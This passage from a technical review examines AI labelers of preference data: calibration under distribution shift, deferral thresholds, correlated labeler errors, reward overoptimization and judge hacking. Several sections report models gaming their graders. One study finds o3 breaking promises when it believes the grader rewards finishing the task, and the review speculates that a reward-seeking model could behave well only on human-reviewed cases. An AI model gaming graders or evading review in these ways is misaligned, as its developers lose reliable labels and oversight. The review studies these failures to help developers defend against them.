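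Human standards also change, sometimes on purpose, as when Anthropic rewrote Claude's constitution in January 2026. A small check by Li and colleagues gives an idea of how much new labels can change measured accuracy. Jev disagreed with a benchmark's labels on 30 of 240 factual verdicts. After a person who could see neither those labels nor the AI verdicts rechecked the disputed cases, only 10 errors remained. Jev's measured accuracy rose from 87.5% to 95.8%, although its verdicts and confidence stayed the same. The recheck corrected faulty labels, but a new labeling policy could change accuracy just as much, in either direction.

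New prompts and responses usually cause covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the right answer for each pair stays the same. Changed standards cause conditional shift, in which the right answer for the same pair changes. The best-known statistical correction, which gives some old cases more weight than others, works only for covariate shift.

### How 90% confidence comes to mean 76%

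Suppose an AI labeler gives 90% confidence to 100,000 labels. Easy pairs make up 95% of them, and the labeler is right on 92% of those. The other 5% are hard pairs, and it is right on only 52% of those. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.90

so it is perfectly calibrated at this level of confidence. If hard pairs grow to 40% of the total, accuracy becomes

0.60 × 0.92 + 0.40 × 0.52 = 0.76

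The labels still show 90% confidence, but 24,000 of them are now wrong instead of 10,000. A threshold of 0.85 still accepts all the labels.

The labeler is still as accurate as before on easy pairs and on hard ones. The reported 90% was always too low for easy pairs and much too high for hard ones, and the two errors canceled out only in the original mix. Every further 10-point rise in the share of hard pairs lowers accuracy by another 4 points. If the labeler had reported 92% for easy pairs and 52% for hard ones, both figures would stay correct in any mix. Calibrating within groups is meant to achieve this, but a new kind of prompt may not belong to any known group.

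Li and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data. They tested Jev on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the writing style of answers while keeping their content fixed. Among pairs where Jev was 90% to 95% confident, it was wrong on 7 of 136 (5%) when both answers were in the same style, and on 26 of 151 (17%) when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one.

### Training changes the pairs

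This kind of shift can happen even if nobody changes the subject or the labeler. Preference labels shape the chatbot, and the chatbot then writes the next responses for labeling. After a round of training, it produces fewer responses like those that lost and more like those that won. In the next batch, obviously bad responses are rare, so more pairs are close calls. Some will be in a style that was uncommon in the first batch. The developer is then applying the old threshold to pairs that the earlier labels helped to create. (Training can also favor responses that exploit the labeler's mistakes, which is a separate problem.)

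Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyzed how reward models fail as the chatbot changes during training. The reward model learns from responses that the chatbot wrote before training. As training continues, the reward model's scores keep rising, while the quality of the responses, as people judge it, levels off or falls. Ackermann and colleagues show that even unlimited labels on the original pairs may not fix this. A reward model with limited capacity can't match human preferences on every pair, and the best fit to the original pairs is generally not the best fit to the pairs the chatbot writes later.

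The loop doesn't always ruin calibration, at least over a short run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) calibrated a decision model on 1,024 labeled answers to mathematics problems, all written by other models. They then froze it and used its probabilities as the reward for training a small language model. On 25,600 answers the small model wrote during training, the decision model's ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 when confidence came from the next-word probabilities of the language model it is based on. The gap between reward and actual accuracy stayed about the same over 100 training steps.

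But when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the small model mostly failed, average confidence was 0.28 and accuracy was 0.17. Harder prompts seem to have hurt calibration more than training did. These were mathematics problems with definite answers, so the result may not apply to longer training on matters of taste.

### What people stop seeing

Once the deferral threshold is in use, people label only the deferred pairs, so they can miss a drop in accuracy on the rest. This is the selective-labels problem, in which a system's own decisions determine which cases get a human label. People would notice the drop if they kept labeling a representative sample of all pairs.

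In the example with 100,000 labels at 90% confidence, reviewers would receive none of the 24,000 wrong ones. Coverage, the number of deferred cases, and the share of those cases on which reviewers overrule the AI could all stay the same. A developer tracking these figures would then see no sign of the problem. If reviewers overrule the AI on 40% of the deferred cases, the error rate among the accepted labels could be 2% or 24%.

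Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that statistics alone can't establish how accurate AI labels are on new cases that have no human labels. Suppose all the new cases look alike, and the AI label is right on either 25% or 75% of them. Without human labels, the developer sees the same data in both situations and has to give the same estimate. The safest estimate is 50%, which is off by 25 points either way. Labels from other cases help only if the developer assumes something about how those cases resemble the new ones. In a live system, humans label the deferred cases, so the developer has to estimate the AI's accuracy on the cases where its label was accepted.

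People can supply the missing evidence by relabeling a random sample of the accepted cases, called an audit sample. Benchmark experiments don't need an audit sample because every pair already has a known answer, so readers of their results can easily overlook the problem.

### Testing a frozen threshold on new work

Li and colleagues tested how a confidence threshold performs when applied to new data. Their system accepts Jev's judgment when its confidence is high enough and otherwise sends the pair to GPT-6 Astra, a stronger OpenAI model, never to a person. In their tests, Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 cost about $12.

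The researchers chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 labeled pairs, then applied it unchanged to 1,610 others. Most of these came from RewardBench, which covers ordinary preferences as well as some reasoning and safety, and the rest from the harder JudgeBench. They set new thresholds for the later live test.

| Pairs | Jev alone | Jev with escalation | GPT-6 alone | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
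| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% |
| Both (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% |
| Live test (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% |

On the 1,610 pairs, the combination of Jev and GPT-6 was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. It could beat GPT-6 because the two models often made mistakes on different pairs, and Jev escalated 85% of the pairs it got wrong.

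The combined figure mostly reflects RewardBench and can hide failures on other benchmarks. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger model, the same procedure gave a threshold of 0.7. Compared with using GPT-5.6 Sol alone, this threshold raised accuracy by 0.8 points on RewardBench but lowered it by 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to set the threshold came from JudgeBench.

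For the live test, the researchers picked two workloads on which Jev was weak. One consisted of correct and incorrect answers to questions in areas such as mathematics, science and coding, and the other of JudgeBench pairs that Jev hadn't judged before. They used 100 labeled pairs from each workload to set new thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The system then escalated 74% of the remaining pairs and matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but the saving shrank to about a quarter of GPT-6's cost.

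Afterward, the researchers had GPT-6 judge the pairs that Jev had settled, which a live system normally wouldn't do. They could then calculate that the old threshold of 0.9 would have escalated 60% of the pairs, nearly twice as many as before, and lost only about half a point of accuracy, a difference that could easily be chance. Jev was less accurate on the new work, but it was also less confident, so the old threshold would have escalated more pairs.

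That adjustment would be much harder with human reviewers. At 25 pairs an hour, reviewers would need 12,600 hours to review 31.5% of a million pairs and 29,600 hours to review 74%. A developer with a fixed number of reviewers might have to lower the threshold for accepting AI labels just when the AI labeler was least accurate.

The amount of escalation needed also varied widely by task in Subramanian's tests of a newer version of Jev and another decision model. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the stronger model, escalating 17% of the pairs was enough to match Opus on LLMBar, which tests how well responses follow instructions. On JudgeBench, escalating 60% still left accuracy about two points below Opus.

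### How many local labels a threshold needs

Li and colleagues also simulated setting the threshold with different numbers of labels. They repeatedly drew a small set of pairs, chose the lowest threshold that seemed to lose no more than two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone, and checked it on the remaining pairs. When they relied on the average loss in the small set, the loss on the remaining pairs exceeded two points in about 45% of draws. Extra labels barely changed this rate, because the chosen thresholds were still right at the edge of the limit.

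They reduced the risk to about 5%, with about 100 labels, by using a lower confidence bound. For each pair, d is −1 if only GPT-6 alone gets it right, 1 if only the combination does, and 0 otherwise. The threshold passes if

d̄ − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

where d̄ is the average of d, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of pairs. If the combination loses two pairs out of 100 and gains none, the average loss is exactly two points, which looks acceptable. But s is about 0.14, so the bound is −4.3 points and the threshold fails. In the live test, 0.9 failed on one workload for this reason, and the procedure chose 0.95 instead.

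The bound is too optimistic when the combination and GPT-6 get exactly the same pairs right. In that case s is zero, so the bound is also zero, but an exact calculation from 100 pairs can't rule out a loss of nearly three points.

Separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench reduced the risk further, to 0.6% with 96 labels. Li and colleagues admit that these simulations understate the risk under distribution shift, because the labeled pairs and the test pairs came from the same pool. The 5% risk applies when a developer labels pairs from the new workload, and the risk could be much higher with labels from an old one.

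Local labels are also less useful when confidence separates right labels from wrong ones poorly. On RM-Bench, Jev's AUROC was 0.84 for pairs in matching styles and 0.76 when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. A threshold of 0.99 would still have matched GPT-6's accuracy on those harder pairs, but only by escalating 76% of them. When Jev had to spot made-up facts in chatbot responses without reference material, its average confidence was 0.91 but its AUROC was 0.50, so no threshold would have helped.

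### Distance from the training data

Another approach is to measure how far a new pair is from the data on which a model was trained. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* does this with a reward model that compares two responses directly, trained on 6,766 human-labeled pairs. For each new pair, the model calculates a score difference, g, and an uncertainty, u:

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

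φ is a list of numbers that represents the pair inside the model, and λ is a constant. The matrix Σ is computed from the training pairs, so φᵀΣφ is small when many of them had similar representations and large when few did. The model divides g by u, which moves the prediction for an unfamiliar pair closer to 50/50. A pair on which people are evenly split also gets a prediction near 50/50, but because g is small, and u need not be large. Using separate quantities for g and u therefore distinguishes uncertainty due to a lack of similar training pairs (epistemic) from uncertainty due to human disagreement (aleatoric).

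The reward model's average uncertainty was higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on the data set used for training, and its accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. The researchers escalated the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. On RM-Bench, escalating the most uncertain 44% of pairs raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, while escalating the same number at random raised it to 77.1%. On RewardBench, escalating 42.5% of pairs raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, compared with 89.1% for random escalation. The paper mentions sending uncertain pairs to people only as an idea for future work.

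Distance is clearly better than chance here, but the main experiments don't compare it with an ordinary confidence score. Saeed and colleagues found that distance alone barely predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for another. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, while the models gave confident wrong answers to general-knowledge questions that looked familiar. Saeed and colleagues measured distance differently and didn't use preference pairs, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. A developer who uses a commercial AI labeler usually can't calculate distance-based uncertainty, because that requires access to the model's internals and training data.

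### Recalibrating with new labels

The most dependable remedy is to have people label some of the new pairs. To avoid the selective-labels problem, the developer should choose these at random from all the new pairs, including those above the threshold.

Afrin and Shihab tested how much a few new labels can help. They had eight small open models judge whether answers were correct in eight kinds of task, such as mathematics, coding and summarization. They then adjusted the models' stated confidence using labels from either a different task or the same one. One method was temperature scaling. Another, Platt scaling, can also shift all the confidence scores up or down.

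| Method | Labels from another task | 16 labels from the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

Each figure is the share of tests in which the adjustment made the probabilities worse. New labels helped most with Platt scaling, which is more prone to error when the task changes. Even the best result, from temperature scaling with 16 new labels, had an ECE of about 0.25, which is far too high for a developer to treat a 90% confidence score as 90% accuracy.

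Neither method can normally fix a poor ranking of errors, and the developer has to reset the threshold after changing the scale. When Afrin and Shihab kept the threshold at 0.5 after Platt scaling with labels from other tasks, coverage fell from 74% to 37%, and the combined penalty for errors and deferrals rose.

Setting a reliable error limit takes more than 16 labels. Saeed and colleagues used 160 labels to set new thresholds for each new kind of data, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% among accepted answers. On its original tasks, Qwen3-4B met the target at 4.7%, but the smaller Qwen3-0.6B missed it at 11.6%. When Qwen3-4B sorted financial news by topic, only 7.3% of its answers passed the new threshold, and 27% of those were wrong.

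### Reweighting the old labels

A developer without new labels can try to make the old ones resemble the new data. Conformal methods set a threshold by counting errors in a calibration set, and weighted conformal methods give each case in that set a weight:

w(x) = share of cases like x in the new data / share of cases like x in the old data

In the example where hard pairs grow from 5% to 40%, each old hard pair gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, and each easy pair gets 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63. With these weights, the old labels give the correct accuracy of 76% without any new labels, but the estimate is less precise. If the old sample has 500 labels, only 25 are for hard pairs, and those 25 now carry 40% of the total weight. The weighted sample is about as informative as 140 unweighted labels.

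Weighting works only if the developer can estimate how common each kind of case is in the old and new data, the old sample includes every kind that matters, and accuracy on each kind has stayed the same. Afrin and Shihab confirmed that weighting worked on artificial data built to meet these conditions. It made no difference when they moved from one real task to another. A simple program could tell the old questions from the new ones almost perfectly by their wording, so by that measure the old sample and the new data barely overlapped.

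Ackermann and colleagues had a more favorable case, because a developer that trains a chatbot can calculate how likely the old and new versions are to write any given response. For a pair of responses A and B, the weight is

w = [P_new(A) × P_new(B)] / [P_old(A) × P_old(B)]

If the new version is three times as likely to write each response in a pair, the pair counts nine times as much. The researchers retrained the reward model with these weights at intervals during training, without new labels. The resulting models did better on both summarization and chatbot tasks than models trained the standard way.

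A developer could use the same weights to reset a confidence threshold, although Ackermann and colleagues didn't test this. The weights don't account for new kinds of prompt. They are also little help with responses that the old version almost never produced, because the old sample is unlikely to contain any.

### Drift alarms

A drift alarm compares incoming cases with past ones and warns the developer when they start to differ. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends monitoring the distribution of reward scores and how often automatic checkers disagree. Such monitoring requires a record of normal operation but no human labels.

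Saeed and colleagues found that when all the inputs switched to a new subject, an alarm based on distance from past inputs went off in 97% to 98% of trials, after about a dozen cases. But when only the proportions of the correct answers changed, alarms based on distance or confidence almost never went off. An alarm that tracked how often the model gave each answer caught 95% to 99% of these changes, after about 36 cases.

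That last alarm would need adapting for preference labels. The AI labeler can only answer "first" or "second", and if the developer randomizes the order of the responses, each answer should come up about half the time even when the data change. The developer could instead track how often the labeler picks the longer response or the one with more formatting.

An alarm also doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, changes in how often each answer was the correct one generally did not reduce accuracy. Automatically switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm had mixed results. On general-knowledge questions, the share of trials in which the error rate exceeded 10% fell from 98% to 44% for Qwen3-0.6B, but only from 100% to 84% for Qwen3-4B. On one set of customer requests, that share rose from 20% to 38% for Qwen3-0.6B. An alarm is therefore more useful as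 a reason to collect new human labels than as a trigger for changing the threshold automatically.

None of these alarms can detect a change in human standards, because the pairs, the AI's verdicts and its confidence all stay the same. To detect it, people have to label some cases under the new standard, including cases the AI labeler would not have deferred.

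## Errors made with high confidence

A confident error is a wrong label that the AI labeler gives with confidence above the threshold for deferring to a human. People review only the deferred cases, so a confident error enters the training data without review, and hiring better reviewers can't prevent that.

A high-confidence error can also do more damage than a low-confidence one. When a reward model trains on graded labels, as in Lee and colleagues' method, the strength of each training step depends on the gap between the label and the reward model's current prediction. If that prediction is 50/50, a wrong label of 0.99 pushes the two responses' scores apart about five times as hard as a wrong label of 0.6 (0.49 against 0.10).

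Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, called errors made with high confidence "unknown unknowns" and argued that finding them takes input from outside the model, because the model's confidence does not reveal them. Their method groups cases by similarity and confidence, gets outside labels for some cases in each group, and then concentrates on the groups where errors turn up. It suits errors that cluster, for example because the training data lacked a certain kind of case.

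AI labelers can assign wrong preference labels with high confidence because they share blind spots, because training favors responses they overrate, or because someone (possibly a labeler itself) is trying to mislead the system.

### Blind spots that AI labelers share

A developer could have another AI check the labels that the first one is confident about. This helps only if the checker is right where the first labeler is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether that happens with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five graded 5,003 items that humans had also rated. Each item was a piece of text, such as a learner's essay or a chatbot's reply, with one criterion for judging it.

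Decision models can make the same mistakes as language models, even though they don't write out any reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven data sets with graded scales, 84 in total. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

Some repetition would happen by chance, since a labeler that often gives low ratings will often match another's low rating. To allow for this, the researchers measured how often each language model gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human rating. If the errors were independent, the language models would have repeated 50.3% of them. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

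Higher-priced models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors, and more reasoning effort didn't reduce the repetition. Repetition was most common in Jev's highest confidence band, where a threshold accepts labels.

This limits what escalation to another model can achieve. A two-stage system can beat its second model only on cases where it keeps the first model's label, that label is right, and the second model would have been wrong. With the inexpensive language models as the second stage, the best system that started with Jev was only 2.7 points more accurate than the best single labeler, even though the researchers chose its threshold on the test data. When they chose thresholds on separate data in the main experiment, these systems trailed the best single labeler on six of nine data sets. The systems did cost less than the best language model, often less than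 half as much.

It is far from certain that a human reviewer would have caught most of Jev's confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch defined errors by human ratings. Six of the seven data sets had several raters per item, and the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors in those sets. A single reviewer could easily have given Jev's answer on those 62. The raters were unanimous on the other 10, so a reviewer would very likely have corrected those labels.

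The human raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. This could explain why Jev and the language models gave lower ratings than people, on average, on six of the seven data sets. If so, a reviewer who reads only the same criteria might repeat the mistake.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A larger panel of AI labelers runs into the same problem. If labelers make independent errors and each is right more often than not, a majority vote becomes more reliable with every labeler added. If their errors coincide, extra labelers add little. The effective number of votes puts a figure on this:

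n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of labelers and φ is the average correlation between two labelers' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same items. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent votes divides the variance by k, but correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (k − 1)φ. The effective number is how many independent votes would give an average as precise as that of the k correlated votes.

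*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven model families. The models judged 1,000 items from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item. Their average correlation, φ, was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The formula approaches 1/φ as the number of models, k, grows, so adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. On a task of choosing between two responses, the nine models were worth 2.0 votes.

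All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 290 of those (90.9%). Independent voters of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the 29 failures may be defensible readings, because "right" meant matching the human majority, and ChaosNLI consists of items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. But the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best model alone. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

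In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied preference pairs directly. They made a panel of ten labelers from five small open models, each with two prompts. They also tested leading commercial models from several companies.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families, ChaosNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
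| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The last three rows come from RewardBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent labelers would. Buying labels from three different companies did little to make the errors independent, since errors were about as correlated among commercial models from different companies as among three Gemini models.

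A panel with a low effective number of votes can still label accurately. On the same 400 pairs, a majority vote of the three commercial models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel, which had nearly three times as many effective votes. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number describes how precisely a panel measures an average error rate and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Nor could 3.5 labelers simply replace the ten.

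Treating correlated votes as separate evidence is a mistake. When Hossain and colleagues compared groups of preferred and rejected responses, counting every vote separately made the difference look statistically significant in up to 28% of tests where counting by pairs did not.

Agreement between AI labelers is some evidence that a label is right. Kohli's panel was right more often when it was unanimous than it was overall. When two labelers give opposite answers to a question with a definite answer, one of them must be wrong, so the developer can send that case to a person. But a rule that accepts every label on which several AIs agree also accepts the errors they share. To count those errors, the developer needs human labels on some of the agreed cases.

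### How selection makes a rare error common

Suppose an AI labeler confidently overrates 1% of the responses that a chatbot writes. In a random sample, that is a small problem. But developers often have the chatbot write many responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest rating, a method known as best-of-n sampling. The chance that a batch of 64 independent responses contains at least one overrated response is

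1 − 0.99⁶⁴ = 0.47

The overrated response tends to win, because the labeler's mistake lifts its rating above those of the good responses. An error that affects one response in a hundred can therefore affect almost half of the selected ones. (Real responses to the same prompt resemble one another, so the overrated ones would bunch together on some prompts, and fewer than 47% of batches would contain any.)

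In a hypothetical example of how this affects quality, a labeler rates 99% of responses perfectly but ranks the other 1%, which are of average quality, above everything else. Quality follows a bell curve and is measured in standard deviations above the average response.

| Responses per prompt | Chance that an overrated one wins | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.0 |
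| 16 | 15% | 1.5 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.2 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.2 |

Choosing the labeler's top-rated response from a larger batch helps at first, because the best accurately rated response gets better. Beyond a certain batch size, the top-rated response is usually one the labeler has overrated, and nearly all the benefit disappears even as the ratings of the chosen responses keep rising. A confidence threshold offers little protection because the labeler is confident about these overrated responses.

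### Reward overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model in place of human labelers, because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, used the smaller models to select responses, and scored those responses with the large model. With stronger selection, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Researchers call this pattern reward overoptimization.

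For best-of-n sampling, the large model's score R followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd)

The distance d measures how far selection has moved the chatbot's output from where it started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is the rate at which errors reduce it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. More labels and larger reward models generally gave better results.

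Ordinary random errors don't explain the decline. If a rating equals true quality plus independent bell-curve noise, then a response rated s above average has an expected true quality of

s × V_quality / (V_quality + V_noise)

where V stands for variance. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. That is disappointing, but a higher rating still means a better response on average. Gao and colleagues concluded that the decline must come from noise of another shape or from some other failure. Rare, large overratings like those in the invented example are one possibility.

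*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes the same pattern in methods that skip the reward model and train a chatbot directly on preference labels. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits those results.

More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the real improvement that a set of comparisons can support:

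improvement ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence allowed in training, σ is the spread of quality among responses, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further training can't raise the limit on improvement. If p is 0.01, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises that limit by only about 20%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, which again used a large reward model in place of people, the results closely fit the predicted square root of a logarithm.

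The proof allows noisy labels only if their errors are independent of each other. An AI labeler that always overrates the same kind of response breaks that assumption, so its labels may support less improvement than the same number of labels with random errors.

### Training against a language model

Recent experiments show the same thing when the labeler is a language model. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training then favored the answers it had accepted. On new problems, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate did not inflate and accuracy rose slightly.

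Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length, which left room for a larger gap between acceptance and accuracy. A labeler can overrate only wrong answers, so the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason and was right 76% to 88% of the time, the gap was only about 9 to 13 points.

Training also produced errors that other labelers shared. A Gemma model from Google that played no part in the training accepted 76% of the wrong answers before it and 92% afterward. A panel that required a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model all to agree still accepted 55%. Training against the whole panel raised the share of wrong answers accepted by a larger Qwen model outside the panel from 56% to 85%. Checking a trained model's responses with a different AI labeler is therefore weaker protection than it seems.

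The effect also appeared without training. When Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each coding problem and kept the one a labeler rated highest, the gap between the labeler's acceptance rate and the programs' real success rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. The success rate itself rose only from 27% to 29%.

On the mathematics problems, the labeler accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before judging, compared with 71.9% when its instructions only told it to recompute the solution. But this method requires a labeler that can solve the problem, and it made the smallest labeler worse on the coding task. It also requires an answer that the labeler can compare with its own, which many preference pairs don't have.

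Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against labelers of different strengths. The smaller model started with 33% of its test answers correct. After 150 steps of training against a weak labeler, that labeler accepted practically all its answers, but only 9% were correct. With the strongest labeler, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Better labelers were generally harder to fool, but none of the 12 combinations of model and labeler raised average test accuracy by more than 4 points. (Training the smaller model on correct answers didn't clearly help it either, so only the larger model's lack of progress is clearly due to the labelers.)

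One of the accepted answers contained an ordinary addition error. The problem involved three children who had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The answer derived each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest labeler scored it 0.82 on a scale that Wang had calibrated before training, so a threshold of 0.8 would not have sent it to a person for review.

A flaw in the labeler does no harm in training until the model produces a response that exploits it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often the starting model produced each type of bad response by how often the labeler accepted it. In the 12 runs of the main experiment where training led to exploitation, the type with the highest product came first every time, while the type that the labeler accepted most often came first in only six.

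If a model writes 256 responses per training step, a type of bad response that makes up 1% of them and gets past the labeler 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step. In their main runs, Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation below about 1.9 rewards per step. They had to plant the bad responses in the starting model because it rarely produced them otherwise. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few honest answers earned a reward. These findings may help explain why short training runs can look safe, as in Agnihotri and Kapoor's 100-step experiment. A developer who tests only the labeler may also fix the wrong flaw first, because exploitation depends on how often the model produces each type of bad response as well as how often the labeler misses it.

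### Models that aim at the grader

In all these experiments, a model could find overrated responses by trial and error, but a model with some idea of what its grader rewards could aim for them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor.

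Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

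One experiment compared versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The late version broke a promise it had made 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The effect of beliefs about the grader thus grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

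Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend on average across 14 coding tests, where the preferences concerned harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Beliefs about what users, developers or the law preferred had a much steadier effect when the documents gave those parties conflicting preferences, so the trend seems specific to the grader.

The tests used unfinished versions of one model and covered coding rather than ordinary preference labels. The invented documents may also have affected the model in ways the researchers didn't intend. But the result undermines the natural defense of finding confidently overrated responses and training against them. A reward-seeking model might learn only that the grader now scores those examples differently. If such a model could also identify which cases go to people, it could behave well on those and produce whatever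 the AI labeler rates highly on the rest. Højmark and colleagues did not test that possibility.

### Deliberate manipulation

Confident errors can also be intentional. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained against one AI labeler can learn to produce text that misleads stronger ones. A person could also write misleading text on purpose, and an AI labeler could misstate its own confidence. A test on human-labeled pairs would reveal misstated confidence only if the labeler behaved the same way in the test as in use.

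Theoretical work on deferral has begun to address attacks, mainly on the router, which assigns each case to the AI or to an expert. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which the AI and the experts are already fixed, and an attacker makes a small change to a case so that the router assigns it wrongly. In preference labeling, such an attack could keep bad responses from reaching human reviewers, or overload the reviewers with easy cases.

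Their defense trains the router for the worst case. For each training case x, it considers every altered version x′ that satisfies

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ

where γ is the largest change the attacker can make, and penalizes the router for the most harmful one. The exact penalty is too hard to minimize, so they use a surrogate loss and prove that it is consistent with the best worst-case routing.

On a standard set of images with simulated experts, an ordinary router was 72.8% accurate without an attack, 17.2% under a general attack, and 13.4% when the attacker steered cases to the weakest expert. The new method was 67.0%, 49.8% and 64.8% accurate in the same three conditions. It was also much more robust to attacks than ordinary routers when predicting house prices and detecting objects in photographs.

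The guarantee is hard to apply to preference labels because it covers only changes smaller than γ. That limit makes sense for the brightness of pixels, but text has no equally natural measure of distance. Adding "not" to a sentence is a small edit that reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. The guarantee also concerns how close the router comes to the best possible worst-case result, which may itself be poor.

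Montreuil and colleagues' most important assumption is that the attack changes only the router's decision. They calculate the loss for each choice from the unaltered case, as if the AI and the experts would still give the same answers. But a response written to mislead an AI labeler changes the labeler's answer and may raise its confidence. A system that defers only when confidence is low then accepts the wrong label, even though the router is working correctly. The error stays hidden unless people also check a random sample of accepted labels.

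## What cancer screening and content moderation show

Breast cancer screening poses much the same problem as preference labeling. Radiologists have more images than they can comfortably read, AI judges many of them well, and hospitals have to decide which ones still need a person. The evidence is stronger than for preference labels because researchers have tested ways of making that decision in studies of tens of thousands of women. Hospitals also learn of many of their mistakes, since a missed cancer is often diagnosed later.

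### Risk and comparative skill

Hospitals can use AI to direct radiologists' attention in two ways. They can triage by risk, giving more human attention to cases where harm is more likely. They can also defer by comparative skill, giving radiologists the cases they are more likely than the AI to judge correctly, as the deferral rule requires.

Triage by risk and deferral by comparative skill can lead to opposite decisions. If a mammogram shows an obvious tumor, the AI and the radiologist will both spot it. Triage by risk sends the image to two radiologists because it probably shows cancer. Deferral by comparative skill leaves it to the AI because a radiologist would reach the same verdict.

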